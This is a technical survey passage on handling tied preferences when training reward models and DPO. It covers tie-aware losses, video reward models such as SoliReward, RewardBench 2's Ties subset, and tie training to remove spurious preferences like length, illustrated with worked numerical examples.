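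On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, the tie-aware loss did better than ordinary DPO in seven of eight comparisons.

| Model and loss | No ties | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 6.46 | 6.35 | 6.20 | 6.14 |
| Mistral 7B, tie-aware | 6.74 | 6.62 | 6.41 | 6.24 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 6.69 | 6.52 | 6.73 | 6.71 |
| Llama 3 8B, tie-aware | 6.74 | 6.67 | 6.91 | 6.69 |

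For Mistral, the tie-aware loss had its largest lead when the training data contained no ties. On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, its average lead was 4.8 percentage points without ties and between 0.4 and 1.8 points with them. Without ties, the lead must come entirely from the margin on decisive pairs. Mistral's MT-Bench score also fell steadily as ties replaced decisive pairs, while Llama's peaked when 20% of the pairs were ties.

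The researchers also trained Mistral on human votes from Chatbot Arena, once without ties and once with 17% ties. They measured how often each model gave the higher reward to the response that people (for Arena) or GPT-4 (for UltraFeedback) had preferred.

| Threshold | UltraFeedback, no ties | UltraFeedback, 20% ties | Arena, no ties | Arena, 17% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 76.4% | 75.0% | 77.5% | 76.3% |
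| 0.1 | 77.2% | 76.4% | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| 0.2 | 77.7% | 76.4% | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| 0.5 | 77.3% | 76.9% | 77.5% | 77.9% |
| 0.8 | Training failed | 75.5% | 77.3% | 76.4% |
| 1.2 | Training failed | 75.3% | Training failed | Training failed |

On Arena votes, including ties in the training data raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points at a threshold of 0.1 and by only 0.3 points at 0.5, and lowered it at 0.8. On UltraFeedback, including ties lowered accuracy at every threshold where a comparison is possible. Differences of about a point could easily be due to chance, since the UltraFeedback test set has only 1,500 pairs.

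The threshold that worked best with Arena's ties, 0.1, is also too low to describe Arena's voters. Under the Rao–Kupper model, even identical responses would tie only 5% of the time at that threshold, and a dataset with 17% ties requires a threshold of at least 0.34. Researchers tune the threshold to make training go well, as they do a learning rate, so its value should not be read as the smallest difference people notice.

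None of these experiments compares a tie-aware loss with one that uses the same margin on decisive pairs but leaves out ties, across enough training runs to rule out chance. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on *world models*, which predict how an environment will respond to actions, does isolate the choice between dropping ties and splitting them. Its comparisons came from an automatic judge that preferred whichever prediction was closer to the truth, so a tie meant that two predictions had exactly the same error. The researchers ran two training methods in three simulated environments, with five runs each. In the puzzle game Sokoban, including ties as split labels reduced the simpler method's error from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised the error of the researchers' own method from 0.078 to 0.085. The margins of error overlap, and most of the other differences were smaller. Including ties made no consistent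 difference even though they recorded exact equality, and the researchers continued to drop them.

### Tie-aware losses in 2026

Language model developers still mostly use the plain Bradley–Terry loss, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* presents as the standard in October 2026. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the lack of ties first among the loss's limitations, but its suggested remedies, such as a minimum gap between winner and loser, do not add a tie outcome.

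Tie-aware losses have been adopted more widely in reward models for generated video. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced one at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, citing the work on language models. Professional annotators compared 182,000 pairs of videos from 12 generators on visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt, and could declare a tie on each.

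The researchers trained one reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss and another with the Rao–Kupper loss, then compared their reward gaps on a validation set. The Bradley–Terry model gave many tied pairs sizeable gaps. The Rao–Kupper model kept most tied pairs near zero and still gave large gaps to pairs with a clear winner. This is the most direct evidence that the Rao–Kupper loss works as intended, because the experiment used a separate reward model and a large number of human ties, unlike the DPO experiments. The comparison doesn't show how much the better gaps improved the videos.

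Liu and colleagues set the threshold at 1.61 because it worked well in practice. At that value, two equally good videos tie two thirds of the time. *Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent, uses the same threshold, but its ties arise differently. Five annotators scored each video from 1 to 3 on the same three qualities, and the researchers added up the scores, giving visual quality half the weight of each of the other two. Totals that differed by at most one point counted as a tie. If the weights are 2, 2 and 1, a video that is one step better in visual quality alone ties, while one that is a step better in motion wins. There is no particular reason to expect a threshold tuned for annotators who pressed a tie button to fit ties produced by this rule.

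Cheng and colleagues also found that a tie-aware loss did not stop the reward model from learning shortcuts. Their data included 12,000 pairs in which a real video was automatically labelled better than a generated one. The loss kept widening the reward gaps on these easy pairs, and the model learned superficial signs of generated video at the expense of the finer differences between similar videos. The researchers therefore capped the gap on easy pairs at the average gap on hard ones. Their formula for the final loss has no term for ties, so it is unclear how much the ties contributed to their results.

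*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), another video project with authors at Tencent, uses split labels instead of a threshold, and only when both videos in a pair are good.

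## Equally correct answers: the Ties test in RewardBench 2

Some requests have several equally correct answers, and any other answer is wrong. If a user asks for a colour of the rainbow, for example, any of the seven colours will do. A good reward model should give these seven answers almost the same reward and give "pink" a much lower one. A rater who calls "red" and "green" a tie is indifferent between them, so the ideal gap between their rewards is zero.

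The rainbow question comes from *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models developed mainly at the Allen Institute for AI. It has 1,865 prompts in six subsets. In five of them, which cover factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety and staying on topic ("Focus"), the reward model has to score one correct response above three incorrect ones. The sixth subset, Ties, contains prompts with many correct answers.

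### How the researchers built the subset

Most of the benchmark's prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, but the researchers wrote the 102 Ties prompts themselves, with help from AI models. They produced the answers by varying the system prompt (the standing instructions a language model receives), then checked them by hand. Some prompts have more than 20 answers, according to the project's documentation as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software.

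### The scoring rule

The Ties score combines two conditions. Let $c_{\max}$ and $c_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest rewards among the correct answers, and $w_{\max}$ the highest reward among the wrong ones.

1. Every correct answer must outscore every wrong one: $c_{\min} > w_{\max}$.
2. The gap between correct and wrong answers must exceed the spread among correct ones: $c_{\min} - w_{\max} > c_{\max} - c_{\min}$.

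Malik and colleagues describe the second condition in words, and the formula is based on the strictest reading of "gap". They combine the two results in a weighted score but do not state the weights. The rewards below are invented.

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| Green | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Violet | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Indigo | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Pink (wrong) | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Brown (wrong) | 0.9 | −0.5 |
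| Gap between correct and wrong | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Spread among correct | 0.5 | 3.0 |

Both models meet the first condition, but only model A meets the second. Model B's reward drops more from red to indigo than from indigo to pink. An ordinary accuracy test would not detect this, because both models give their highest reward to a correct answer.

A model that meets the second condition always meets the first, since the spread cannot be negative. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number changes neither result, so a model cannot pass by shrinking its rewards. The rule sets no limit on the spread among wrong answers.

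Guessing gets 25% on the other subsets but almost never works on Ties. If a prompt had seven correct and seven wrong answers, random rewards would meet the first condition once in 3,432 tries. A score of 80 on Ties is therefore not equivalent to 80 on Focus.

### How gaps between correct answers reduce variety

Malik and colleagues want reward models to avoid "overly strong or arbitrary preferences" among correct answers. Such preferences matter because RLHF turns reward gaps into differences in how often the language model gives each answer. At the optimum, RLHF multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the penalty strength, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. Suppose a language model starts by naming each of the four correct colours equally often and never gives a wrong answer.

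| Colour | Before training | Model A, $\beta = 1$ | Model B, $\beta = 1$ | Model A, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 25% | 31% | 63% | 70% |
| Green | 25% | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Violet | 25% | 23% | 9% | 3% |
| Indigo | 25% | 19% | 3% | 0.5% |

With model B's rewards, the language model loses most of its variety without becoming more accurate. The last column shows that passing the Ties test doesn't prevent this. The test compares one reward gap with another, but the loss of variety depends on how large the gaps are relative to $\beta$. Equal rewards can't create variety either. If the language model already says "blue" 80% of the time, giving all seven colours the same reward doesn't change that percentage.

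Malik and colleagues also trained language models with 17 of their reward models, but they measured performance on nine tasks rather than the variety of the answers. They therefore did not test whether a low Ties score leads to less varied output.

### Results for reward models and AI judges

The table compares Ties scores with the average over the other five subsets, calculated from the published results.

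| Model | Type | Ties | Other five subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 88.3 | 73.6 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Reward model | 86.2 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | AI judge | 85.4 | 69.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | AI judge | 83.7 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AI judge | 83.4 | 75.9 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 83.2 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o | AI judge | 78.2 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AI judge | 69.7 | 67.4 |
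| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | AI judge | 67.2 | 77.0 |

With 102 prompts, the margin of error on a score near 80 is roughly eight points, so the top six are too close to rank. Still, the subset has a large influence on the leaderboard. The overall score is an unweighted average of the six subset scores, so each Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as each of the 495 Focus prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came seventh overall, but would have come first without Ties.

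AI judges have to rate Ties answers one at a time, because there are too many to compare in a single prompt. Malik and colleagues found that judges using a scale of 1 to 10 often give several answers the same rating. Coarse ratings made GPT-5 poor at picking the best of four responses in Landesberg's experiment, but they can help on Ties, where a judge that gives every correct answer a 10 and every wrong one a 1 gets a perfect score. This may be why GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 do better on Ties than their other scores would suggest, though it evidently did not help Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

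Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models on two preference datasets, Tulu and Skywork. The table shows the Ties score of their best model from each combination.

| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 56.1 | 57.5 | 60.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 62.4 | 56.0 | 87.6 |

The reward models were trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, on pairs that each had a winner. A reward model can therefore learn to give correct answers similar scores without training on labelled ties. The starting model, the training data and model size all made a large difference to the score. The 70-billion-parameter version of the Llama model scored 88.3.

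A reward model's Ties score predicts its usefulness for best-of-n selection less well than its scores on most other subsets. Across 113 reward models, the overall benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance when the reward model picked the best of 16 responses. The correlation was lower for Ties and Focus, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the tasks not requiring those skills. The lower correlation for Ties is expected, because best-of-n uses only the top-scoring answer, and models A and B would both pick "red".

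### Later scores are hard to compare

Researchers still use the benchmark. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) includes all six subsets, but other papers have changed or dropped the Ties test. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) reports that explicit grading criteria raised Qwen3-32B's Ties score from 56.86% to 82.35%, its largest gain on any subset. These percentages match 58 and 84 out of 102, which suggests that each prompt counted as either right or wrong. *Auto-Rubric* attributes the gain to more decisive judgements in ambiguous cases, but under the original scoring rule, a judge would lose points for becoming more decisive between correct answers.

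*VERA* (2026), a method for training AI judges, improved Ties results over two other training methods. Its version of the test has the judge select answers and ignores the size of the gaps, and the paper warns that its scores are not comparable with the published ones. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) leaves the subset out because it is scored differently. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026), whose judges must pick one best response, also leaves it out.

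Developers can also tell a judge what the test rewards. In *Reflective Context Learning* (2026), the starting instructions for RewardBench 2 include one to keep the scores of correct answers close together. A judge that passes with this instruction may not behave the same way without it.

### SoliReward: ties between good videos only

Lian and colleagues used the same idea to train SoliReward, their reward model for generated video. Their annotators watched one video at a time and marked it as a pass or a fail on a particular quality, such as whether people's bodies stayed intact. The researchers then made 350,000 pairs of one pass and one fail, and 150,000 pairs of two passes, which they treated as ties in training. They left out pairs of two fails.

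They preferred single ratings because annotators agreed on them more often. Raw agreement among five annotators was 77% when they rated single videos and 55% when they compared two. Agreement corrected for chance was also higher for single ratings (0.49 against 0.35).

They trained on pass–pass ties to stop the reward model from favouring passes with some superficial feature. Otherwise, the video generator would learn to produce that feature instead of making better videos.

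But two videos that both fail may be bad to very different degrees. One might show a slightly bent finger and the other a melting face. If the reward model scored them alike, a generator that improved from melting faces to bent fingers would earn no extra reward.

The researchers tested three versions of the reward model by using each to train the same generator, HunyuanVideo. Human fidelity is an automatic measure of how realistic and consistent the people in the videos look. The motion score comes from VideoAlign, the researchers' name for Kuaishou's tie-aware reward model.

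| Pairs used to train the reward model | Reward model accuracy | Human fidelity | Motion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | – | 0.843 | −0.10 |
| Pass–fail | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.17 |
| Pass–fail, pass–pass and fail–fail | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.07 |
| Pass–fail and pass–pass | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.33 |

Adding pass–pass ties barely changed the reward model's accuracy but clearly improved the videos. Human fidelity also rose with a simpler reward model design, from 0.867 to 0.886. Most of the main gain came from keeping people's identities consistent throughout a video (0.786 to 0.860), while the anatomy score hardly changed. The results have no margins of error, so it is unclear how much they would vary between training runs.

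The comparison is weaker evidence against fail–fail ties. The version that included them appears to have used a loss like VideoAlign's, with a separate tie outcome, so both the loss and the data changed. VideoAlign's ties also mean something different. Its annotators watched two videos together, so a tie between two bad ones meant they judged them about equally bad. Nobody compared SoliReward's failed videos with each other. Leaving out fail–fail pairs therefore makes sense for SoliReward, but that doesn't show VideoAlign should do the same. Arena's "both are bad" votes, like SoliReward's fails, don't show that two answers are equally bad.

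### When flat rewards stop helping

SoliReward's advantage also depends on how the generator learns. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of videos, and the training method calculates an *advantage* for each one:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation. Training makes videos with positive advantages more likely and those with negative ones less likely. The next table uses invented rewards for two groups. The uneven reward model strongly favours one of the good videos, and the flat one favours it only slightly.

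| Videos in the group | Uneven rewards | Advantages | Flat rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three good, one bad | 8, 4, 4, 0 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | 4.4, 4, 4, 0 | 0.72, 0.50, 0.50, −1.72 |
| Three good | 8, 4, 4 | 1.41, −0.71, −0.71 | 4.4, 4, 4 | 1.41, −0.71, −0.71 |

In the mixed group, flat rewards encourage all three good videos instead of just the favourite. In the group with only good videos, the two reward models have the same effect, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small difference in reward. Nearly flat rewards should therefore preserve variety less and less as the generator improves, and only exactly equal rewards would avoid this.

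Giving good videos similar rewards is also of little use if the gap between good and bad videos shrinks. When Lian and colleagues added a penalty that trained the reward model to classify videos as pass or fail, its accuracy stayed the same, but the average gap between passes and fails fell by a fifth. Human fidelity then dropped from 0.900 to 0.883. In an extreme case from *IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for video reward models, a model called LiFT rated 61% of pairs as ties and was right on only 51% of the rest.

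### When correct answers still differ

The main objection to giving all correct answers the same reward is that they may differ in ways users care about. In TraceJudgeBench's moderate-gap pairs, for example, annotators nearly always preferred the better-supported of two correct answers. A reward model that scored all correct answers alike would not reflect that preference.

*Prioritizing the Best* (2026), which studies models that reason about images, takes the opposite approach to SoliReward. An AI judge ranks the responses that pass a correctness check, and may place several in the same tier. If it ranks A first, B and C joint second, and D last, they receive 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 before the method subtracts the group's average. D gets the lowest of the four rewards even though its final answer is correct.

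The Ties rule allows for mild preferences of this kind. In the worked example, model A could raise its reward for red from 4.1 to 5.9 and still pass. SoliReward's loss doesn't allow for them, because it pulls the rewards for any two passes towards equality. Lian and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend pass–pass ties only for qualities where any difference between two passes is negligible. Whether a person in a video has the right number of arms probably meets that standard, but how well a video matches a detailed description may not, because one pass can match it better than another.

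Benchmarks can also mislabel which answers are correct. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found a prompt in RewardBench 2's safety subset that asked for the recipe for Big Mac sauce. One response was detailed and the other concise. The paper describes both as reasonable, but the benchmark counts one as wrong, so a reward model that scored them equally would lose marks.

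## Tie training: using ties to remove irrelevant preferences

SoliReward's developers trained on ties between good videos so that their reward model would not favour superficial features. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) propose a general version of this idea called *tie training*. The developer adds pairs of equally good responses to the ordinary training data and either picks each pair's winner at random or enters the pair twice, with a different winner each time. The loss function stays the same.

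Tie training is meant to make the model ignore spurious features, such as length, that correlate with quality in the training data but do not make a response better. Moya and colleagues call features that do make a response better *causal*.

### Why correct labels may not be enough

Their main theorem says that preference training generally gives some weight to spurious features, even with correct labels and unlimited data. It covers both DPO and reward models. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, list the assumptions in plain words:

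- The reward is a weighted sum of features, and training changes only the weights.
- No combination of spurious features tracks quality perfectly.
- No label favours the worse response.
- The developer can collect unlimited pairs from the same source.
- The weights change little during training, so reward gaps stay well below 1.

The argument is easiest to follow with one causal feature, substance, and one spurious feature, length. In each pair, the winner's lead on a feature is the winner's value minus the loser's. Let $m_c$ and $m_s$ be the average leads in substance and length, $v_c$ and $v_s$ the averages of the squared leads, and $k$ the average product of the two leads.

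When reward gaps are small, each label widens its gap with a push of about $\frac12 - \frac14 \times \text{gap}$. Training settles where the pushes on each weight cancel out. For a reward model, the weight on length is then

$$\theta_s = \frac{2\,(v_c m_s - k\,m_c)}{v_c v_s - k^2}.$$

None of these quantities depends on the number of pairs, so more data from the same source only makes the estimate of the same weight more precise. The values in the table are for $v_c = v_s = 1$, $k = 0.5$ and $m_c = 0.4$.

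| Winner's average lead in length | Weight on substance | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.07 | −0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

In this example, the winners' lead in substance alone predicts that they will be longer than losers by 0.2. If they are longer by more than that, the reward model learns to favour length. If they are no longer than losers on average, it learns to penalise length, because length is still correlated with substance. Moya and colleagues call these two mechanisms mean bias and correlation leakage.

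The middle row is an exception, which the word "generically" in the theorem allows for. It matters because it includes the standard model of raters, the Bradley–Terry model. If raters follow this model and respond only to causal features, the two routes cancel exactly, and with unlimited data the weight on length is zero. The routes also cancel in this formula if raters always pick the better response and the feature differences are normally distributed. So the theorem does not show that spurious weights are inevitable.

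There are still good reasons to expect them. The first training step raises each weight in proportion to the winner's average lead, so in the middle row, length initially gains half as much weight as substance. If a developer stops training early, the model keeps some of that weight. In one simulation by Moya and colleagues, the raters followed the Bradley–Terry model and ignored the spurious features. The weights on those features rose above their predicted values, then drifted down, but were still above them after 15,000 steps.

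A spurious weight does no harm as long as the correlation holds. With the weights in the last row, the average reward gap in favour of the better response is 0.35. If the length difference reverses, so that better responses are shorter by the same amount, the average gap falls to 0.19.

### How balanced labels close a gap

Suppose a reward model gives the longer of two equally good responses a higher score. The next table shows how strongly each possible label affects the gap between the two scores.

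| Current gap | Label favours the longer response | Label favours the shorter response | Average push towards zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 wider | 0.50 narrower | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 wider | 0.73 narrower | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.12 wider | 0.88 narrower | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.01 wider | 0.99 narrower | 0.49 |

When a reward model scores one response above another, a label that contradicts this ranking changes the scores more than a label that agrees with it. Training on equal numbers of both labels therefore shrinks the gap between the scores until it reaches zero, where the labels' effects cancel.

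The push on each weight equals the push on the gap multiplied by how much the responses differ in that feature. Suppose the reward is twice the substance plus half the length, and the responses differ only in length, by two units. The gap is then 1. The average push on the length weight is $0.23 \times 2 = 0.46$ downwards, and the push on the substance weight is $0.23 \times 0 = 0$.

Tie training works for features the developer has never thought of, as long as some tied responses differ in them. If both responses in every tie use the same number of headings, it won't reduce a preference for headings.

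In the formula for $\theta_s$, adding ties of this kind only increases $v_s$. If ties make up a share $t$ of the data and their average squared difference in length is $q$, then $v_s$ grows by $\frac{t}{1-t}\,q$. Starting from the last row of the first table, the weights become:

| Ties in the data | Average squared length difference in ties | Weight on substance | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
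| None | – | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 5 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.78 | 0.03 |

The weight on substance rises towards 0.80, the value it would have if the reward model ignored length. Ties with large differences in length are much more effective than ties with small ones.

With one spurious feature, ties always shrink its weight in this model, because they increase only the denominator. With several such features, the theorem also assumes, roughly, that adding ties does not strengthen the pull towards spurious features. The ties don't have to be exact. In simulations, the method still worked well when the tied responses also differed in causal features, as long as those differences were small. The variance of the causal differences was a fiftieth of that of the spurious ones.

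Entering each tie both ways is safer than labelling it at random. Random labels help only if they average out over many pairs, but a large network that trains repeatedly on the same pairs could memorise each label instead. Two-way labels prevent this. They are equivalent to the evenly split labels that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, except that each two-way tie counts twice as much.

A developer could also collect pairs in which the better response is the shorter one. Thornley and colleagues accept that such pairs reduce a length preference faster. If the reward model scores the longer response higher by 1, the loss gradient reducing that gap is 0.73 for a label favouring the shorter response and 0.46 for a tie entered once in each direction. At a gap of 5, the two gradients are almost equal. But the developer has to know which feature to target, and too many of these pairs would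 make the reward model favour shorter responses, whereas ties have no further effect once the gap reaches zero.

### Neural networks and hotel choices

Moya and colleagues tested the method on small neural networks that had to pick the better of two items. They scrambled the causal and spurious features together so that the networks did not receive them as separate inputs. After training, they reversed the relation between the spurious features and quality. Networks trained without ties picked the better item only about 25% of the time, worse than guessing, whether they were trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% with 32,000 pairs.

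The published settings suggest why more data did not help. Each causal feature measured quality with as much noise as signal, whereas one spurious feature appears to have tracked quality almost perfectly, so even an ideal learner would have relied on it. The theorem instead assumes that the causal features determine quality exactly. These settings may be closer to practice, since a reward model has to infer quality from the features it can detect.

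The language model experiment used a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and descriptions of invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. The descriptions also gave irrelevant details such as the street number, the size of the lobby and the number of employees. In the training data, these details had a correlation of 0.99 with quality.

The researchers trained the model with DPO on 5,000 pairs that had a clear winner, then repeated the training with about 2,100 randomly labelled ties added. In an *informative* tie, two hotels of nearly equal quality had opposite irrelevant details, such as the largest lobby and the smallest. In an *uninformative* tie, the details followed the slight difference in quality. The table shows how often the model picked the better hotel.

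| Ties added | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Uninformative | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| One in ten informative | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| One in four informative | 89.4% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| All informative | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Tie training helped a lot and did little harm when the correlation held. Extra data alone cannot explain why informative ties worked better than uninformative ones, because both groups had the same number of ties. But informative ties were clearly better only when the researchers reversed the correlation. When they removed it, every kind of tie gave 82–84%.

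Even the best version did not ignore the irrelevant details. A model that did would have scored about the same in all three tests.

In a separate series of runs, accuracy under reversal rose from 64% to about 75% when just 10% of the data were ties. Increasing the share to 50% raised it only to 86%.

These results show that the mechanism can work in a language model, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers knew which details were irrelevant, and their informative ties varied the same details that the test reversed. They did not test whether ties collected from human raters would make a chatbot less wordy or less inclined to flatter, and Thornley and colleagues name this as the next step.

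### Choosing the most useful ties

A tie has no effect if the reward model already scores both responses equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the ties that would reduce spurious weights the most. They first train a model on the ordinary pairs, then make candidate ties by changing the spurious features of preferred responses while keeping the content roughly the same.

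The more exact of the two selection methods estimates how adding each tie would change the trained model's reliance on spurious features, accounting for how the other weights would adjust. Some ties turn out to increase this reliance. This could happen, for example, if longer responses usually have more headings and the reward model favours both. Ties between responses that differ only in headings would reduce the weight on headings, but the model might then rely more on length to predict the same winners.

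The cheaper method simply picks the ties with the largest reward gaps. If the spurious differences in the pool follow a normal distribution with the same pattern as in the ordinary data, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to

$$m\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right),$$

where $m$ is its current reward gap. A tie with a gap of 2 is then worth about 3.3 times as much as one with a gap of 1, and about 12 times as much as one with a gap of 0.5. Moya, Matlia and colleagues report that, in simple models, neural networks and language models, their selection methods needed fewer ties than random selection for a comparable reduction.

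Picking the ties with the largest gaps is risky if some of the ties are false. A large gap may mean the reward model is relying on a spurious feature, but it may also mean one response is better. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate ties are false and have the largest gaps. A random sample of 100 would contain about five of them, whereas the top 100 would contain all 50.

### Reversing the labels instead

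Random labels on ties reduce a bias in the other pairs but do not cancel it. In the worked example, winners are longer by 0.3 on average, and adding ties does not change that. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, try to cancel the bias by giving every tie a label that opposes it.

One study used DPO to improve language models' answers about documents they had already studied. For each question, it trained the model to prefer a reference answer over the model's own. On questions about long stories, an AI judge found that about two thirds of the model's answers were factually correct. These answers tied with the reference answers on the facts and differed only in style, yet ordinary DPO trained the model to avoid them.

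*Style-Debiased DPO* keeps the usual label if the model's answer is wrong and reverses it if the answer is right. If a share $p$ of the answers is wrong, each reversed pair gets the weight $\frac{p}{1-p}$. With two wrong answers and three right ones, the weight is $\frac23$, and the total push towards the reference style is $2 - 3 \times \frac23 = 0$. This leaves only the factual differences in the two unreversed pairs for the model to learn.

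| Training | Accuracy on story questions |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 56.2% |
| Ordinary DPO, original settings | 52.8% |
| Ordinary DPO, most correct answers dropped | 56.5% |
| DPO with a correction for length | 57.3% |
| Style-Debiased DPO | 59.2% |

Each figure is from the best point in training, which overstates the performance of all the methods. Across three runs, Style-Debiased DPO averaged 58.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, so its lead over the length correction is uncertain. The gap between ordinary DPO and Style-Debiased DPO was much larger on questions about facts that change over time, such as which football club a player belonged to in a given year. On these questions, ordinary DPO lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8%, and Style-Debiased DPO raised it to 98.2%, though in a single run.

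Yamamoto and Kawahara did not test random labels on the same pairs, so their experiments do not show whether reversing the labels works better than tie training. Reversed labels also reward the model for giving its own correct answers, which may help for reasons unrelated to style.

The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair. As the model learns the factual differences, the ordinary pairs change it less, and the reversed pairs can begin to dominate. The researchers therefore had to limit how much they trained the model.

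An early version also shows how one-sided labels can teach something unintended. Every reference answer ended the same way, and the reversed labels taught the model to avoid that ending. The model could no longer stop, and it repeated the same sentence until it reached the length limit. The researchers fixed this by leaving the end-of-text marker out of the loss. Randomly labelled ties would not have pushed the model consistently away from the ending.

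### Keeping or discarding close pairs

These results also bear on whether developers should discard close pairs, as Meta did for Llama 3. Discarding a tie is usually better than forcing a winner, as the DPO experiments by Chen and colleagues suggested. But on the story questions, dropping pairs with correct answers only brought DPO back to roughly its starting accuracy. Yamamoto and Kawahara tried nine combinations of filter strength and learning rate, and none raised accuracy by more than 0.6 percentage points.

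The formula for $\theta_s$ shows why. Discarding ties does not change the winner's average lead in length among the remaining pairs, so it adds no new bias but does not reduce the existing one.

Balanced labels can correct that bias, but they also erase any real difference between the two responses. For example, if the pairs that GPT-5 scored equally in Landesberg's experiment were treated as ties, this would throw away many preferences that GPT-5 got right when comparing the responses directly.

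An alternative is to find the slightly better response in each close pair and train on that label. Thornley and colleagues argue that this helps little when the difference is tiny, because the label's effect on the causal weights shrinks with the difference. It also takes more work, and a judge with even a slight preference for length will tend to pick the longer of two nearly equal responses. Their argument is convincing for very close pairs, but when the difference is larger, the label contains information worth keeping, provided the judge's mistakes do not favour a spurious feature.

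### When the judge misidentifies ties

A biased judge can also produce ties that pass its bias on to the reward model. Suppose a judge values two extra units of length as much as one unit of substance. It will declare a tie when one response is two units longer but has one unit less substance. Training on balanced labels for that pair pushes the reward model's weight on length towards half its weight on substance, instead of towards zero.

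In the worked example, adding 30% genuine ties with large length differences lowered the weight on length from 0.27 to 0.07. If this judge picks the ties instead, and their length differences are just as large, the weight rises to 0.31. It would also miss the most useful ties, because it prefers the longer of two equally good responses, much as GPT-5.5 preferred cited answers in TraceJudgeBench.

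Careless ties are less harmful. If 30% of the data is ordinary pairs with random labels, all the weights in this model fall by 30%, so their proportions stay the same.

In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that a developer never knows which responses are equally good, only which ones look equally good to a judge. They suggested labelling ordinary pairs after a quick look but checking ties much more carefully. The authors agreed that this would reduce the weight on whatever impresses a hasty judge, but said it could not correct mistakes that the careful judge also makes.

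The story questions show how much checking matters. When the AI judge saw only the two answers, it rated about 89% of the model's answers as factually equivalent to the reference. With the original story and a stricter scoring method, the share fell to about 67%. If the stricter verdicts are right, about a quarter of the original ties were false.

Thornley and colleagues suggest that companies could use ties their raters have already declared. This would be cheap, but many of those ties do not fit the method. A rater who can't choose between a quick, dull soup and a slow, delicious one has declared a tie between recipes that differ in two causal features. Training on balanced labels would adjust the weights on speed and flavour until the two recipes scored the same. "Both are bad" votes have the same problem when one bad answer is much worse than the other.

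They also suggest having a language model change a response in many ways without changing its quality, then asking human or AI judges to confirm that the two versions are equally good. Such pairs are more likely to differ only in spurious features, and the judges can focus on whether the edits added or removed anything that matters.
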